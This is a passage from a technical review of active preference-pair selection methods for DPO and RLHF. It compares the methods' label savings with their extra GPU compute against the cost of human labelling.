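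Other papers have adapted active selection to DPO. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Kveton and colleagues, 2025) applies D-optimal design to DPO and bounds the worst-case error in the estimated log-odds of each preference. The bound limits how wrong the model can be about which response the rater prefers, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will write better responses. *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF* (Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses the Sharpe ratio, a measure from finance that divides an investment's expected excess return by its variability.

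The positive result for ActiveDPO is compatible with the negative one for APL, because Lin and colleagues also found APL unreliable and Oh and colleagues didn't test a gradient rule. A direct test would compare both rules with random pairs, using the same models, judges and number of labels, and would measure general ability as well as reward.

### Computing cost against labelling cost

Active selection can save answers, but it uses more computing time. Oh and colleagues found that each cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds with APL and 9 seconds with random pairs, or about 20 times as long. As with AERO, the extra computation matters less when people provide the labels, because it takes just under three minutes on one GPU, while a person may need five minutes to compare two summaries. APL would therefore be worth running if it saved one comparison per cycle, but in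 most of these tests it saved none.

ActiveDPO uses more computation per label, because it needs gradients for 3,000 responses to choose 50 pairs. Lin and colleagues argue that people's time usually costs far more than this computation.

For quality-gap selection, most of the extra compute goes to generating responses that nobody will compare. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that generating all the responses took 600 GPU-hours, scoring them with the judge took another 600, and running the selection loop took 32. Double reversed Thompson sampling needs scores for only two responses per prompt, but they scored every response to make their experiments easier.

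From these figures we can estimate the computing time for 10,000 pairs chosen by double reversed Thompson sampling and for 60,000 random pairs, which gave worse results with DPO. If every response takes the same computing time to write and to score, the chosen pairs take about 110 GPU-hours and the random ones about 80, because a random pair needs only two responses instead of 30. With an AI judge, the rule therefore needs fewer labels but more computing time. If people made the comparisons at five minutes each, the chosen pairs would take them about 830 hours and the random pairs 5,000, so roughly 65 extra GPU-hours would save more than 4,000 hours of human work.

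With the pool cut to the five largest and five smallest models, double reversed Thompson sampling kept 0.090 of its 0.112 gain and needed a third as many responses. Melikidze and colleagues suggest going further by choosing which models to query before any of them generates a response.
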